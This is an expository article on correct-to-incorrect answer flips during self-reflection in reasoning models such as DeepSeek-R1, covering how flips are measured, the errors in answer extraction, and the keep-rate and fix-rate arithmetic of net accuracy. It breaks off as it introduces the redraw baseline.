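# Correct-to-incorrect answer flips during self-reflection in reasoning models

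## What reasoning models do after they reach an answer

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working before it answers. It produces a reasoning trace, which can run to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), and then a short reply for the user. The model often states an answer long before the trace ends, then goes back over what it has written. It may redo a calculation, try a formula on a small case, or start again by another method. Often the result stays the same, but sometimes the model corrects a wrong answer, and sometimes it abandons a right answer and finishes with a wrong one.

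Developers presented this rechecking as a strength from the start. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, the post that introduced o1 in September 2024, says the model learned "to recognize and correct its mistakes". The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, along with its weights (the numbers that make up the trained network), so anyone can run the model and read its traces in full. Most of what researchers know about rechecking comes from R1 and other open-weight models.

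### Training on answers that a program can check

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model called R1-Zero by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a score. They started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which had only learned to continue text from web pages and e-books. In each round, the model gets a question, with an instruction to put its reasoning in one marked block and its answer in another, and writes 16 separate responses. A program compares each final answer with the known correct one or, for a programming task, runs the code on test cases. A correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0 (Science News, *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models*). Responses that keep to the format earn a further reward, but nobody grades the reasoning itself.

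The training algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then turns the rewards $r_1, \dots, r_{16}$ into an "advantage" for each response:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_{16})}$$

If 4 of the 16 responses are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. GRPO raises the probability of the responses with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others.

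Every token of a response shares that response's advantage. If one of the four correct responses contains three rechecks that changed nothing, training makes those rechecks more likely along with the rest of the response. If another response reached the right answer halfway through, rechecked it and ended wrong, training makes the correct first half less likely too. Over many thousands of responses these accidents should average out, so that training favors rechecks that rescue more answers than they spoil over rechecks that do the reverse. But training doesn't consistently encourage or discourage rechecks that change nothing, because the reward doesn't depend on length. There is therefore reason to expect trained models to recheck usefully on balance, and also to expect many idle rechecks to remain.

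Training raised R1-Zero's score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its responses grew steadily longer. For R1 itself, the team added a round of fine-tuning on thousands of example traces before the reinforcement learning. They also fine-tuned smaller Qwen and Llama models on some 800,000 samples. These "distilled" models, which appear throughout the research on flips, learned to write "wait" by imitation, without reinforcement learning.

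### A right answer found and lost

Take an invented problem: how many whole numbers from 1 to 100 are divisible by 3 or by 5? A trace might read:

> There are 33 multiples of 3 up to 100 and 20 multiples of 5. Six numbers are multiples of both: 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90. 33 + 20 − 6 = 47. The answer is 47. Wait, let me double-check that. The 6 multiples of 15 are in both lists, so I counted them twice. That means I have to subtract them twice. 33 + 20 − 12 = 41. The answer is 41.

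The correct answer is 47. The recheck is right that 33 + 20 includes the six multiples of 15 twice, but wrong that they must therefore be subtracted twice. Subtracting them once leaves each counted once, as the question requires, and subtracting them again removes them from the count entirely. The result, 41, is how many numbers are divisible by exactly one of 3 and 5.

Here 47 and 41 are candidate answers, points at which the trace states an answer to the question asked. The numbers 33, 20 and 6 are not, though a model may well recheck those too. Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, sorted each pair of successive candidate answers by whether the earlier and the later one were correct, which gives five outcomes:

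| Earlier answer | Later answer | Outcome | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 | 47 | right answer kept | confirmatory recheck |
| 47 | 41 | right answer lost | harmful flip |
| 41 | 47 | wrong answer repaired | useful flip |
| 41 | 41 | wrong answer kept | confirmatory recheck |
| 41 | 53 | one wrong answer exchanged for another | no standard name |

Forgetting to subtract at all gives 53. Reflection is any part of a trace that re-examines earlier work. A recheck is a kind of reflection that tests a result already stated. If the model had dropped the subtraction method and listed the numbers one by one, that would be a change of approach.

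*When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) reports a harmful flip of this sort on a problem from the 2024 AIME. With a budget of about 4,000 tokens, a model labelled R1-32B reached the correct answer, 220, by a standard counting argument. With 8,000 tokens, it went on to write that it might have overcounted, reconsidered the boundary cases and settled on 198.

The "wait" in the invented trace is a hesitation marker, and such words are the easiest sign of rechecking to search for. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) names "wait" and "alternatively" as common signs of reconsideration. *From Emergence to Control* (2025) searched R1's outputs for seventeen terms and found that "wait" alone made up about 97.2% of the hits. But the word can also introduce remarks that change nothing. Among their examples of fine-tuning data, Guo and colleagues print a sample trace for a toy program that looks up dictionary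 entries. Near the end of the trace, "Wait" opens three remarks, about capital letters, quotation marks in the output, and odd inputs, and none of them changes the program. A model that imitates such traces could learn to use the word without learning to find mistakes.

### Three settings and five benchmarks

Researchers study rechecking in three settings, and results from one may not apply to another. In the simplest, the model rechecks without being prompted and the researcher only reads the trace. This setting is closest to ordinary use, but the researcher doesn't control when the model rechecks. If the model rechecks more often on difficult problems, traces with rechecks will have lower accuracy than traces without them, even if rechecking does no harm.

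A researcher can instead make the model keep reasoning by inserting a cue, typically "Wait", at the point where it was about to stop. This lets the researcher choose which answers are reviewed, but the model has to continue a text it would have ended. The remaining option is a second pass, in which the model finishes and then receives the question and its own answer again with a request to review them. The request itself may hint that something is wrong.

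Nearly all of this work uses the same few sets of questions. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a yearly competition for strong school students in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. The American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) are the easier multiple-choice contests that lead up to it. MATH-500 is a sample of 500 competition problems, in five levels of difficulty, from the larger MATH collection. OlympiadBench contains olympiad-level mathematics and physics problems. GPQA Diamond is a multiple-choice test of graduate-level physics, chemistry and biology, and is the only one of these sets that isn't mainly about mathematics.

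MATH-500 is much easier than AIME. When Kang and colleagues wrote in 2025, the best models scored above 95% on MATH-500, while scores on AIME ranged from 30% to 80%. When nearly every first answer is right, a recheck has few errors to correct and many correct answers that it could change to incorrect ones.

Mathematics dominates because a program can check the answers. Science News notes that this also makes reinforcement learning better suited to mathematics than to matching people's tastes in chatbot replies. It makes flips easier to count too, since a candidate answer in the middle of a trace is usually a short number or expression that a program can compare with the correct one. A paragraph of a legal opinion can't be checked this way, so any claim about harmful flips in that kind of work rests on much weaker evidence.

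### The "aha moment" and the first objection

Guo and colleagues highlighted self-correction with an excerpt in which an intermediate version of R1-Zero works on the equation $\sqrt{a - \sqrt{a + x}} = x$. The model squares twice, arrives at a fourth-degree polynomial, writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." and starts again. They presented this as an example of what reinforcement learning can do unaided. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* repeated DeepSeek's claim that the model had learned on its own to check its work.

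The excerpt is weak evidence for that, because it shows reflection but not a repaired error. The printed part contains no candidate answer before or after the "wait", and the new attempt starts with the same squaring as the old one.

The team also counted ten reflective words, including "wait", "mistake" and "verify" but also "but" and "however". These words became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. The team doubled the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at about step 8,200, so some of that spike may reflect the longer limit.

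Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) objected within weeks in *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training*. They gave 500 MATH questions to base models from several families, before any reinforcement learning. They sampled eight responses per question at each of ten temperatures (the temperature sets how random the output is) and searched for phrases such as "recheck" and "let's try again". Every family except Llama-3.x produced them, so reinforcement learning did not create the behaviour in those families.

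They then read responses from one of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and found four patterns: reflections confirmed a right answer, corrected a wrong thought, introduced an error into a right answer, or went in circles without reaching an answer. In their example of the third pattern, x = 12 becomes x = 4. This is an early record of a harmful flip, and it occurred in a model they had not trained with reinforcement learning. They called reflections that fail to improve the solution "superficial", and reported that in the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, most reflective phrases appeared in responses with wrong final answers.

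I would not put much weight on that last count by itself

A small model gets most of these problems wrong. With the same style of prompt, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B solves about a third of MATH-500, so almost any phrase would appear mostly in wrong responses.

Liu and colleagues also argued that responses grow longer in training because of how the reward works, not because reflection emerges. They trained a small model on Countdown, a game in which the player combines three or four numbers to reach a target. Up to step 88, the model mostly learned to follow the format and stop in time, and its responses got shorter. After that, it gained more reward by trying more combinations, and its responses grew longer again. They interpreted this as reinforcement learning turning superficial reflection into effective reflection, so they were disputing where rechecking comes from more than whether it eventually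 helps.

The post did not test DeepSeek-V3-Base, the base model behind R1-Zero. In March, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran it on 500 MATH questions for *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* and found that it also wrote "wait" and "Aha!" before any reinforcement learning. Correct responses averaged 621 characters in the base model and 4,965 in R1-Zero, an eightfold increase. If DeepSeek counted reflective words per response, length alone could account for the whole rise in those words.

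Next they tested whether reflection in R1-Zero is associated with higher accuracy. For each question that had drawn at least one reflecting response in eight tries, they sampled 100 responses and compared those that reflected with those that did not. On nearly half the questions, the reflecting responses were no more accurate. This comparison is better than the earlier one because it holds the question fixed, but attempts at the same question can still differ. If the model rechecks mainly when an attempt is going badly, the reflecting responses were already less likely to be correct, and equal accuracy could hide a real benefit from reflection.

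Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026) traced the habit to training data in *Inherited, Not Invented* by following the word "wait" through the training histories of open models. In 18 reinforcement-learning runs from base models that lacked the word, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 points, yet in 17 of the runs "wait" stayed below 0.05 occurrences per 1,000 tokens. In OLMo-3, whose developers released every stage of the model, the rate rose from 0.04 to 4.03 during mid-training, when they added reasoning traces to the data. Reinforcement learning applied directly to the finished base model then raised it from 4.9 to 12.4. So reinforcement learning can make the word more frequent but seldom introduces it, at least in models of up to 32 billion parameters.

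R1-Zero is about twenty times larger than that, and Kou and colleagues did not trace it. But the revised version of *DeepSeek-R1* acknowledges that the web pages used to train V3-Base included many answers from OpenAI's models, and that the base model's training data therefore contained a good deal of reasoning text. This is at least as consistent with R1-Zero inheriting the behavior from its base model as with R1-Zero discovering it spontaneously.

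Qwen Pilot (2026), a team at Alibaba, still listed the "aha moment" among the field's milestones, while warning about cherry-picked examples. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) found that such shifts in reasoning are rare and seldom improve accuracy.

Rechecking could still catch errors even if it is a habit learned from other traces. If it does, models should be more likely to recheck wrong answers than right ones, and most of the answers they abandon should be wrong. If rechecking is only a learned way of expressing doubt, "wait" should be about equally likely after right and wrong answers, and the next answer should be no better than a fresh attempt at the problem. Distinguishing these possibilities requires a record of the answer before and after each recheck, which word counts and comparisons of whole responses don't provide.

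## How a trace is turned into a sequence of answers

To count flips, a researcher has to reduce a trace of perhaps 10,000 tokens to a short list of answers and mark each one right or wrong. In mathematics, marking the answers is fairly easy, but finding them is harder because models don't state them in any fixed way. The trace about multiples of 3 and 5 contains "The answer is 47", but the model could as easily have written "that leaves 47" or "47, I think".

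Researchers use three methods to extract the sequence of answers from a trace. A second language model reads the trace and labels the answers, a program searches for set phrases, or the researcher cuts the trace short and makes the reasoning model answer immediately. The choice affects the results, since one method can find a correct-to-incorrect flip in a trace where another finds none.

### A second model labels the answers

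Kang and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, as the labeller. It received the problem and the trace, with every line numbered, and returned a list of line numbers, each paired with an answer. They instructed it to work out what quantity the problem asks for, without solving the problem or judging whether an answer is correct.

The labeller records an answer from a line if the line gives the quantity the problem asks for, or if only a "trivial final step" remains, which the labeller carries out itself. Many contest problems need this rule. For example, if a problem has a result of the form m√n and asks for m + n, and a line ends in 12√18, the labeller simplifies it to 36√2 and records 38. If the problem asks for the remainder after division by 1,000 and a line gives N = 123456, it records 456. It may not solve a new equation or work through cases, and it skips lines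 that give only a bound or an intermediate quantity. It records each restatement of an answer as a separate entry. In doubtful cases, it includes the line if one trivial step would settle the answer. A separate program compares each entry with the answer key.

Four people then checked 426 labelled answers from 100 randomly chosen traces. They judged that 94.1% came from a line that presented an answer, and that 94.0% were in the form the problem asked for. The team also repeated the labelling with a second model and a second set of instructions, and all four combinations of model and instructions placed the first answer at similar points in the traces. This suggests that the labelling is consistent, although both models could make the same mistakes.

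The four checkers saw only lines that the labeller had picked out, so nobody knows how many answers it missed. A missed answer can hide a flip. If a trace goes from right to wrong to right and the labeller misses the wrong answer, the record shows only right answers. If it misses the first answer, the record incorrectly starts with the second.

The rules also count some things as answers that a stricter reader would leave out. The checkers' instructions gave "So the answer is 5?" as a valid answer. A model that writes "33 + 20 − 6 = 47" on one line and "The answer is 47" on the next produces two entries, so the record shows a confirmatory recheck when the model only repeated itself. The trivial-step rule can also credit a model with an answer it never wrote. If a trace reaches 36√2 and the model then adds 36 and 2 incorrectly, the record shows 38 followed by a wrong answer, which counts as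 a harmful flip.

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) used a stricter rule in *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*. A sentence counts only if it contains an answer and the model could plausibly stop within the next couple of sentences. "Therefore, I think the answer is X" counts, while "Maybe the answer is X" and "Let me make sure X is the correct answer" do not. Their labelling reached an average precision of 0.89 against their own hand labels (precision is the share of labelled sentences that really are answers). The error rate was no lower than with Kang and colleagues' rule, but the two checks used different traces and different definitions of an answer, so a sentence that fails the stricter rule might pass Kang and colleagues'.

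### A program searches for set phrases

Labelling hundreds of thousands of traces with a large model is slow and expensive. In *Know When to Stop*, Lee, Dai and colleagues (2026) wanted to use intermediate answers during reinforcement learning to reward the stretches of a trace that lead to a right answer and penalize those that lead away from one. They trained on 16,500 problems with 16 responses to each, or about 264,000 traces. To find these answers, their program searches for mathematical answers that the model has put in a box, "the answer is X", and similar wordings.

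They also gave the loss of a right answer a formal definition. Let $a^*$ be the correct answer and $(\hat a_1, \dots, \hat a_K)$ the answers found in the trace, in order. The trace shows *answer drift* if

$$\hat a_K \neq a^* \quad \text{and} \quad \hat a_i = a^* \ \text{for some } i < K.$$

A trace shows drift if its last answer is wrong and at least one earlier answer was right. A harmful flip is a change from a right answer to a wrong one between two successive answers. If the right answer is 47, the sequence 47, 41, 47 contains a harmful flip but no drift, because the model recovers. The sequence 47, 41, 47, 41 contains two harmful flips and counts once as drift. Every trace with drift has at least one harmful flip, so the share of traces with drift can't exceed the share with a harmful flip. Drift is closer to what a user cares about, but it doesn't count right answers that the model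 abandoned and later recovered.

Set phrases miss any answer the model words differently, such as "that leaves 47". They also match sentences that mention an answer without asserting it, such as "if the answer is 47, then the list must contain 6 repeats". Lee and colleagues report no error rate for their patterns, so it's hard to say which kind of mistake is more common.

Once the program finds the right phrase, it still has to read the answer correctly. *The Shape of Overthinking* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which it applies only to the final answers in 6,000 traces on AIME problems. The program takes the last boxed result or, if there is none, a number after "final answer:" or "answer:". It removes commas, dollar signs, text-formatting commands and final periods, then requires an exact match with the answer key. This is reasonable for AIME, where answers are whole numbers, but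 on MATH-500 it would mark 0.5 wrong if the key had 1/2.

### The researcher cuts the trace and makes the model answer

In the third method, the researcher cuts a trace off partway, adds the marker that ends the reasoning, and has the model answer immediately. Repeating this at many points gives a sequence of answers. The method doesn't depend on how the model words its answers in the trace. Each answer is what the model would have given if it had had to stop there, unlike the candidate answers discussed so far, which the model stated in the trace itself.

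*When More Thinking Hurts* cut each trace every 500 tokens, from 500 to 16,000, and counted a flip whenever the answer changed from one cut to the next. If the model loses a right answer and recovers it between two cuts, this count misses both changes. The experiment also inserted "Wait" whenever the model tried to finish early, so many of the later answers come from reasoning that the model was forced to continue.

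The paper's table of flips also doesn't match its caption. According to the caption, the count for each budget includes all flips from that budget up to 16,000 tokens, so it can't increase as the starting budget rises. But the count of harmful flips rises from 31 at 1,000 tokens to 83 at 16,000, where no later cuts remain. It isn't clear what the counts measure.

In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut the trace after every sentence and recorded the model's answer at each cut, starting with an answer given before any reasoning. This finer record was very noisy. On problems with numerical answers, the answer changed an average of 7.15 times per trace for Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, and 13.02 times for the open-weight GPT-OSS-20B on its high reasoning setting.

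Many of these changes lasted only a sentence or two. To remove them, the team accepted a new answer only after the model had given it at several consecutive cuts. For example, if the forced answers to a multiple-choice question are C, C, C, B, C, C, C, D, D, D, the raw sequence has three changes. If an answer has to hold for three cuts, the single B disappears and only the change from C to D remains. This smoothing reduced the average number of changes by about four fifths, from 7.15 to 1.64 for Qwen3-4B and from 13.02 to 2.35 for GPT-OSS-20B.

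Most of those brief changes probably come from stopping the model in the middle of a calculation. After a sentence such as "that would give 41, which can't be right", 41 is the most recent number, and a model that has to answer at once may well repeat it. Smoothing removes many of these changes, but it also removes a correct answer that the model actually reached and then abandoned two sentences later.

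The numerical results have another weakness. Datta and colleagues recorded only the most probable single token at each cut, reasoning that most of the answers were one token long. Qwen's models split numbers into separate digits, so 47 and 41 both begin with the token "4", and this method would miss a change from one to the other.

Cutting a trace short also produces answers before the model has worked anything out. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared forced answers from R1 and GPT-OSS-120B with the judgments of a second model, which read the same partial trace and reported which option, if any, it had reached. On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mostly test recall, forced answers matched the model's eventual answer from early on, well before the second model could find a conclusion in the text. On GPQA Diamond, both methods started near chance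 and improved at more similar rates.

The labelling and cutting methods therefore measure different things, particularly on easy questions. If a model would have answered correctly from the first sentence, but considers a wrong option in writing before returning to the right one, a labeller may record a useful flip even though the forced answers don't change. On hard multiple-choice questions with four options, one guess in four is right by luck. If the trace then ends on a wrong answer, the lucky guess is recorded as a lost right answer, even though the model never had a reason to believe it.

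Some experiments cut at a fixed share of the trace instead of a fixed length. *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025) defines two measures for this: the share of problems solved with the full trace that remain solved after the cut, and the share of unsolved problems that become solved. The second measure is more relevant here because a problem that the model solves only after the cut may indicate a harmful flip. However, asking the model to answer again can also change the result, even without a cut. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (2026), which studied programming tasks, controlled for this by having models write a new answer from the full trace. These answers reproduced the original correctness and served as the baseline for cuts at 25%, 50% and 75%.

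*Beyond the Last Answer* (2025) describes a variant that lets the model finish its reasoning from each intermediate point before it answers. This avoids half-finished calculations, but each answer then depends on reasoning that was not in the original trace. The answers tended to vary most when the original trace ended in a wrong answer.

Kang and colleagues' data allow one direct comparison of labelled and forced answers. While preparing training examples, they cut traces just after a labelled answer and had the model finish. The model's answer differed from the labelled one in less than 0.5% of cases, so a labelled answer is usually the one the model would have given at that point. These cases were favourable, though, because the team had kept only traces that ended correctly and stated the correct answer more than six times.

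### Flips that are not changes of mind

The most obvious example of a false flip is a change from a tentative guess. Suppose a model working on the multiples problem writes the four lines below. The columns show how each rule would probably apply to them.

| Line in the trace | Kang and colleagues | Cheng and colleagues | Set phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maybe the answer is 47. | 47 | none | 47 |
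| Taking off the 6 twice would leave 41. | 41 | none | none |
| No, once is enough, so it's 47. | 47 | 47 | none |
| The answer is 47. | 47 | 47 | 47 |
| **Flips counted** | one harmful, one useful | none | none |

None of these readings is plainly wrong. The model considered 41 after 47 but never adopted it, so 41 should count when measuring how often models waver, but not when measuring how often rechecking overturns a settled answer.

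Misreading the format of an answer produces false flips, in which the model's answer hasn't changed. Suppose a problem asks for the last three digits of a number, and the model writes "The answer is 456", then adds "since N = 7000456" and puts the full number in a box. A program that takes the boxed number as the answer records a right answer followed by a wrong one. The trivial-step rule prevents this mistake because the labeller reduces both lines to 456.

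An error in the answer key can reverse the direction of a flip. If the key to the multiples problem wrongly gave 41, a model that corrected 41 to 47 would appear to have changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. For this to happen, the key must contain the same wrong answer that the model gave earlier, which should be rare when the answer is a number from 0 to 999 and less rare when there are only four options. Boppana and colleagues removed 420 of the 5,700 questions in MMLU-Redux (7.4%) because the dataset's annotations marked them as faulty, although not every fault was in the key.

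The last source of false flips is a trace that runs out of tokens. Lee and colleagues illustrate answer drift with two problems from the 2025 AIME, and both seem to be examples of this. The correct answer to the first is 279. Before their training, the model computes 2304 − 2025 = 279, starts to verify it, and gets 279 again. It then tries another approach, writes "Maybe the answer is 279, but I need to verify", and reaches the token limit without giving a final answer. The same happens in the second problem with the answer 237.

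The parts of these traces that they print contain no wrong answer. The last answer found is the correct one, so by their own definition neither trace shows drift, unless a missing final answer counts as wrong. A benchmark gives no credit for either a wrong answer or a missing one, but the difference matters a lot for whether rechecking turns right answers into wrong ones. The model in these examples kept rechecking a right answer for too long but didn't replace it, and stopping it earlier would have earned it credit.

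A response may lack an answer because the model reached its token limit or because it stopped early. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) reports both in Olmo-3-7B, an open model, after fine-tuning had damaged its habit of reasoning in full. On chemistry questions, 41.8% of responses broke off without a usable answer, almost all of them at the token limit. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, 55.1% did, but only 0.4% of responses had reached the limit and the rest had stopped early. These rates are far higher than one would expect from an undamaged model, but they show that researchers have to record why an answer is missing before deciding what it means.

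Cheng and colleagues kept only traces that finished within 32,768 tokens, which prevents missing answers from being counted as flips. It also discards some of the longest traces, where a model is likely to have rechecked most.

### Why a 6% error rate matters

Extraction that is right 94% of the time is accurate enough for many purposes, but the effects in question are small enough that its errors matter. Across the eight models that Kang and colleagues studied, the final answer was more accurate than the first by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points on average.

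Suppose that in 1,000 traces the first answer is right 850 times and the final answer 870 times, so rechecking raises accuracy by 2 percentage points. Suppose also that the labeller misreads 6% of the right first answers as wrong, while the program reads every final answer correctly. This difference is plausible because models usually put the final answer in a standard form.

| | Right first answers | Right final answers | Gain |
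|---|---|---|---|
| True values | 850 | 870 | 2.0 points |
| With 6% of right first answers misread | 799 | 870 | 7.1 points |

The measured gain is more than three times the real gain. If rechecking had produced no real gain and 850 final answers were right, the same error would still produce an apparent gain of 5.1 points.

The real damage must be smaller than this, or Kang and colleagues would have measured larger gains. Many of the errors their checkers found probably don't affect the marking. A labeller might record the right value from a line that only mentions it in passing. It might also make the same mistake about an answer's form on every line, so no flip appears.

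Still, their results show signs of the problem. Averaged over the eight models, the gain from first to final answer was about 0.6 points on AIME 2024, 2.1 on AIME 2025, 3.8 on MATH-500 and 6.0 on OlympiadBench. Unlike AIME, the last two sets include answers that are expressions or lists of solutions, which are easier to misread or to extract before they are complete. The difference could also be real, since mistakes on easier problems may be easier to correct. The published figures aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

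A labelling error in the middle of a trace creates a pair of false flips. If a model states the same right answer five times and the labeller misreads the third statement as wrong, the record contains a harmful flip followed by a useful one. Suppose each statement independently has a 6% chance of being misread this way. The probability that two successive answers look like a harmful flip is then 0.94 × 0.06, or 5.6%, and the probability that they look like a useful flip is the same. Even a 1% chance would produce about 1% of each, which matters because Kang and colleagues' rate of useful flips was mostly below 2% of all reflections.

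The check of 426 answers is too small to settle this. The answers come from 100 traces, so they form only about 326 successive pairs. If 2% of those pairs were useful flips, the checkers would have seen only six or seven. A better test would sample the counted flips and have people read the trace around each one.

*When More Thinking Hurts* comes closest to checking for misread answers, with a manual review of 80 harmful flips. In 54 of them, the model explicitly reconsidered a correct answer and rejected it. In 16, it tried another valid method and made a mistake. In the other 10, the text had become repetitive and the answer changed without a clear reason, so at least an eighth of the flips involved no identifiable decision to change the answer. The review had no category for misread answers, and the paper doesn't report whether the reviewers looked for any.

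## The arithmetic of flips and what chance alone would produce

Even an accurate record of answers needs careful interpretation, because a model that never notices a mistake will still change some right answers to wrong ones, and some wrong answers to right ones, by chance when it answers the same problems twice.

### Net and gross flips

Take $N$ traces and mark the first and final answer in each. Let $U$ be the number of traces that go from wrong to right, and $H$ the number that go from right to wrong. Traces that are right both times add equally to both accuracies, so they cancel, and

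$$\text{final accuracy} - \text{first accuracy} = \frac{U - H}{N}.$$

This is an identity, so it holds for any model and any set of problems, provided the same traces appear on both sides. Answers in the middle of a trace don't affect it, because useful and harmful flips must alternate. A model can't lose a right answer twice without recovering it in between. If 47 is correct, the sequence 47, 41, 47, 41 contains two harmful flips and one useful one, for a net loss of one correct answer, which matches the change from the first answer to the last. Counting every flip between successive answers can raise both totals, but only by the same amount.

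The net change in accuracy doesn't determine how many flips were useful and how many were harmful. A gain of 2 points over 1,000 traces could come from 20 useful flips and no harmful ones, or from 170 useful and 150 harmful. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) used accuracies that Huang and colleagues reported in 2024 to calculate the possible range for each total. GPT-4 answered 191 of 200 GSM8K problems correctly at first, and 183 after reviewing its own answers. Only nine answers were wrong to begin with, so GPT-4 corrected between 0 and 9 answers and changed between 8 and 17 from correct to incorrect.

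Sometimes the missing count follows from the rules of the experiment. In another condition, Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 revise only its wrong answers, and the number of correct answers rose from 191 to 195. GPT-4 couldn't change a correct answer under that rule, so it must have corrected exactly four wrong ones.

A net change near zero is just as ambiguous. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had two models review their answers to the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. OLMo-3-7B had 533 right answers before and after, with no flips, because the procedure kept an answer unless the model's output explicitly called for a change. Phi-4-reasoning-plus went from 1,220 right answers to 1,216, the net result of 27 repairs and 31 harmful flips.

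### Keep rate, fix rate and the break-even point

How many right answers a model can lose depends on how many it had, so it helps to separate the model's behavior from the mix of right and wrong first answers. Let $a$ be the accuracy of the first answer. The keep rate $k$ is the probability that the later answer is right given that the earlier one was right, and the fix rate $f$ is the probability that the later answer is right given that the earlier one was wrong. Useful flips then make up a share $(1-a)f$ of all traces and harmful flips a share $a(1-k)$, which gives

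$$\text{net effect} = (1-a)f - a(1-k).$$

*Confidence v.s. Critique* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the two rates as Confidence Level and Critique Score. Reitich calls $f$ the correction rate and $1-k$ the corruption rate, while Zhang calls them the recovery rate and the harm rate. Reitich credits Liu and Meng with independently defining the same pair in 2026.

Suppose a model keeps 95% of its right answers and fixes 25% of its wrong ones. The table applies those rates to 1,000 traces on a hard set of problems and 1,000 on an easy set.

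| | Hard set, $a = 0.6$ | Easy set, $a = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|
| Right first answers | 600 | 900 |
| Harmful flips (5% of these) | 30 | 45 |
| Wrong first answers | 400 | 100 |
| Useful flips (25% of these) | 100 | 25 |
| Right final answers | 670 | 880 |
| **Net effect** | **+7 points** | **−2 points** |

The model rechecks its answers equally well on both sets, but on the easy set it starts with too few wrong answers for its corrections to make up for the right answers it changes to wrong ones.

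Setting the net effect to zero gives the break-even condition:

$$\frac{f}{1-k} = \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

In the example, $f/(1-k)$ is 5, so rechecking helps as long as right first answers outnumber wrong ones by less than five to one, which means a first accuracy below about 83%. Reitich points out that the requirement rises quickly with first accuracy. At 75%, the fix rate has to be more than 3 times the share of right answers lost, and at 95%, more than 19 times. A model with 95% first accuracy that loses more than 1 in 19 of its right answers therefore ends up less accurate even if it fixes every error. This is a serious constraint on an easy set such as MATH-500.

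The table assumes that $k$ and $f$ are the same on both sets, but real rates may well differ. Reitich gives an example in which self-reflection's usual stand-in, a second model choosing between two answers from the first, raised accuracy on easier GSM8K problems and lowered it on harder ones. On problems of one to three sentences, where the first answer was right 78% of the time, the second model's choices corrected about 14% of wrong answers and lost under 1% of right ones. On problems of six sentences or more, where the first answer was right only 54% of the time, they corrected about 4% and lost about 7.5%. The harder group had just 134 problems, and Reitich picked sentence count after trying six features, so the pattern may not hold elsewhere, but the example does show that low starting accuracy doesn't guarantee a gain.

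Average rates can also predict accuracy poorly when the mix of problems changes. In a separate experiment on generated arithmetic problems, Reitich used rates measured on some problems to predict accuracy on others. When both sets had the same mix of five difficulty levels, the prediction from one average pair of rates was off by about 0.8 points. When he used that pair to predict accuracy at each level separately, the average error rose to about 7 points. Using separate rates for each level reduced the error to roughly 4 points.

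### Repeated rounds

If a model reviews its answer again and again with constant $k$ and $f$, accuracy after each round follows from the accuracy before it:

$$a_{t+1} = k\,a_t + f\,(1-a_t).$$

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, solved this for any number of rounds:

$$a_t = a^* - (k-f)^t\,(a^* - a_0), \qquad a^* = \frac{f}{f + 1 - k}.$$

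When $k$ is greater than $f$, accuracy moves steadily toward $a^*$ from any starting point, unless $k = 1$ and $f = 0$. With $k = 0.95$ and $f = 0.25$, the limit is about 83.3%. From 60%, accuracy rises to 67%, 71.9% and 75.3% over three rounds. From 90%, it falls to 88%, 86.6% and 85.6%. The limit is also the break-even accuracy, because accuracy stops changing when repairs equal losses.

Yang and colleagues measured the flip rates in one round and used them to predict the results of five rounds, on a selection from eight models and eight sets of questions. The predictions were close. They also gave Llama3-8B-Instruct starting answers that were 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% correct, and its accuracy converged to the same level each time. When the review prompt asked "Are you sure?", that level was below the model's starting accuracy on GSM8K, so accuracy declined.

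This may not apply to a reasoning trace. In those experiments, the model saw only its most recent answer in each round, whereas in a trace it can see all of its earlier working. It may be less likely to change an answer it has already confirmed four times than one it has just written. Yang and colleagues leave long reasoning traces to future work.

The other problem is that some errors are easier to repair than others. Suppose a model never loses a right answer. Half of its wrong answers are slips, which it repairs half the time in each round, and the rest are misunderstandings, which it never repairs. The first round repairs 25% of the wrong answers. Slips then make up only a third of the remaining errors, so the second round repairs about 17% of them. Accuracy would approach 100% if the repair rate stayed constant, but the misunderstandings keep it below 100% however many rounds follow.

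*Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports something similar. DeepSeek's correction rate levelled off at 20% after one round, while the rates for GPT-3.5 and Claude kept rising through the third, to 68% and 61%. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors but only 22% of DeepSeek's. The paper attributes this to stronger models making fewer errors that are harder to repair. If so, a stronger model has a higher $a$ and a lower $f$, and both make it harder for rechecking to raise accuracy.

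### The redraw: a second answer without any checking

To tell whether a model's rechecks detect errors, we need to know what flip counts to expect if they didn't. The natural comparison is a redraw, a second answer the model gives as if starting over, with no information about whether the first was right.

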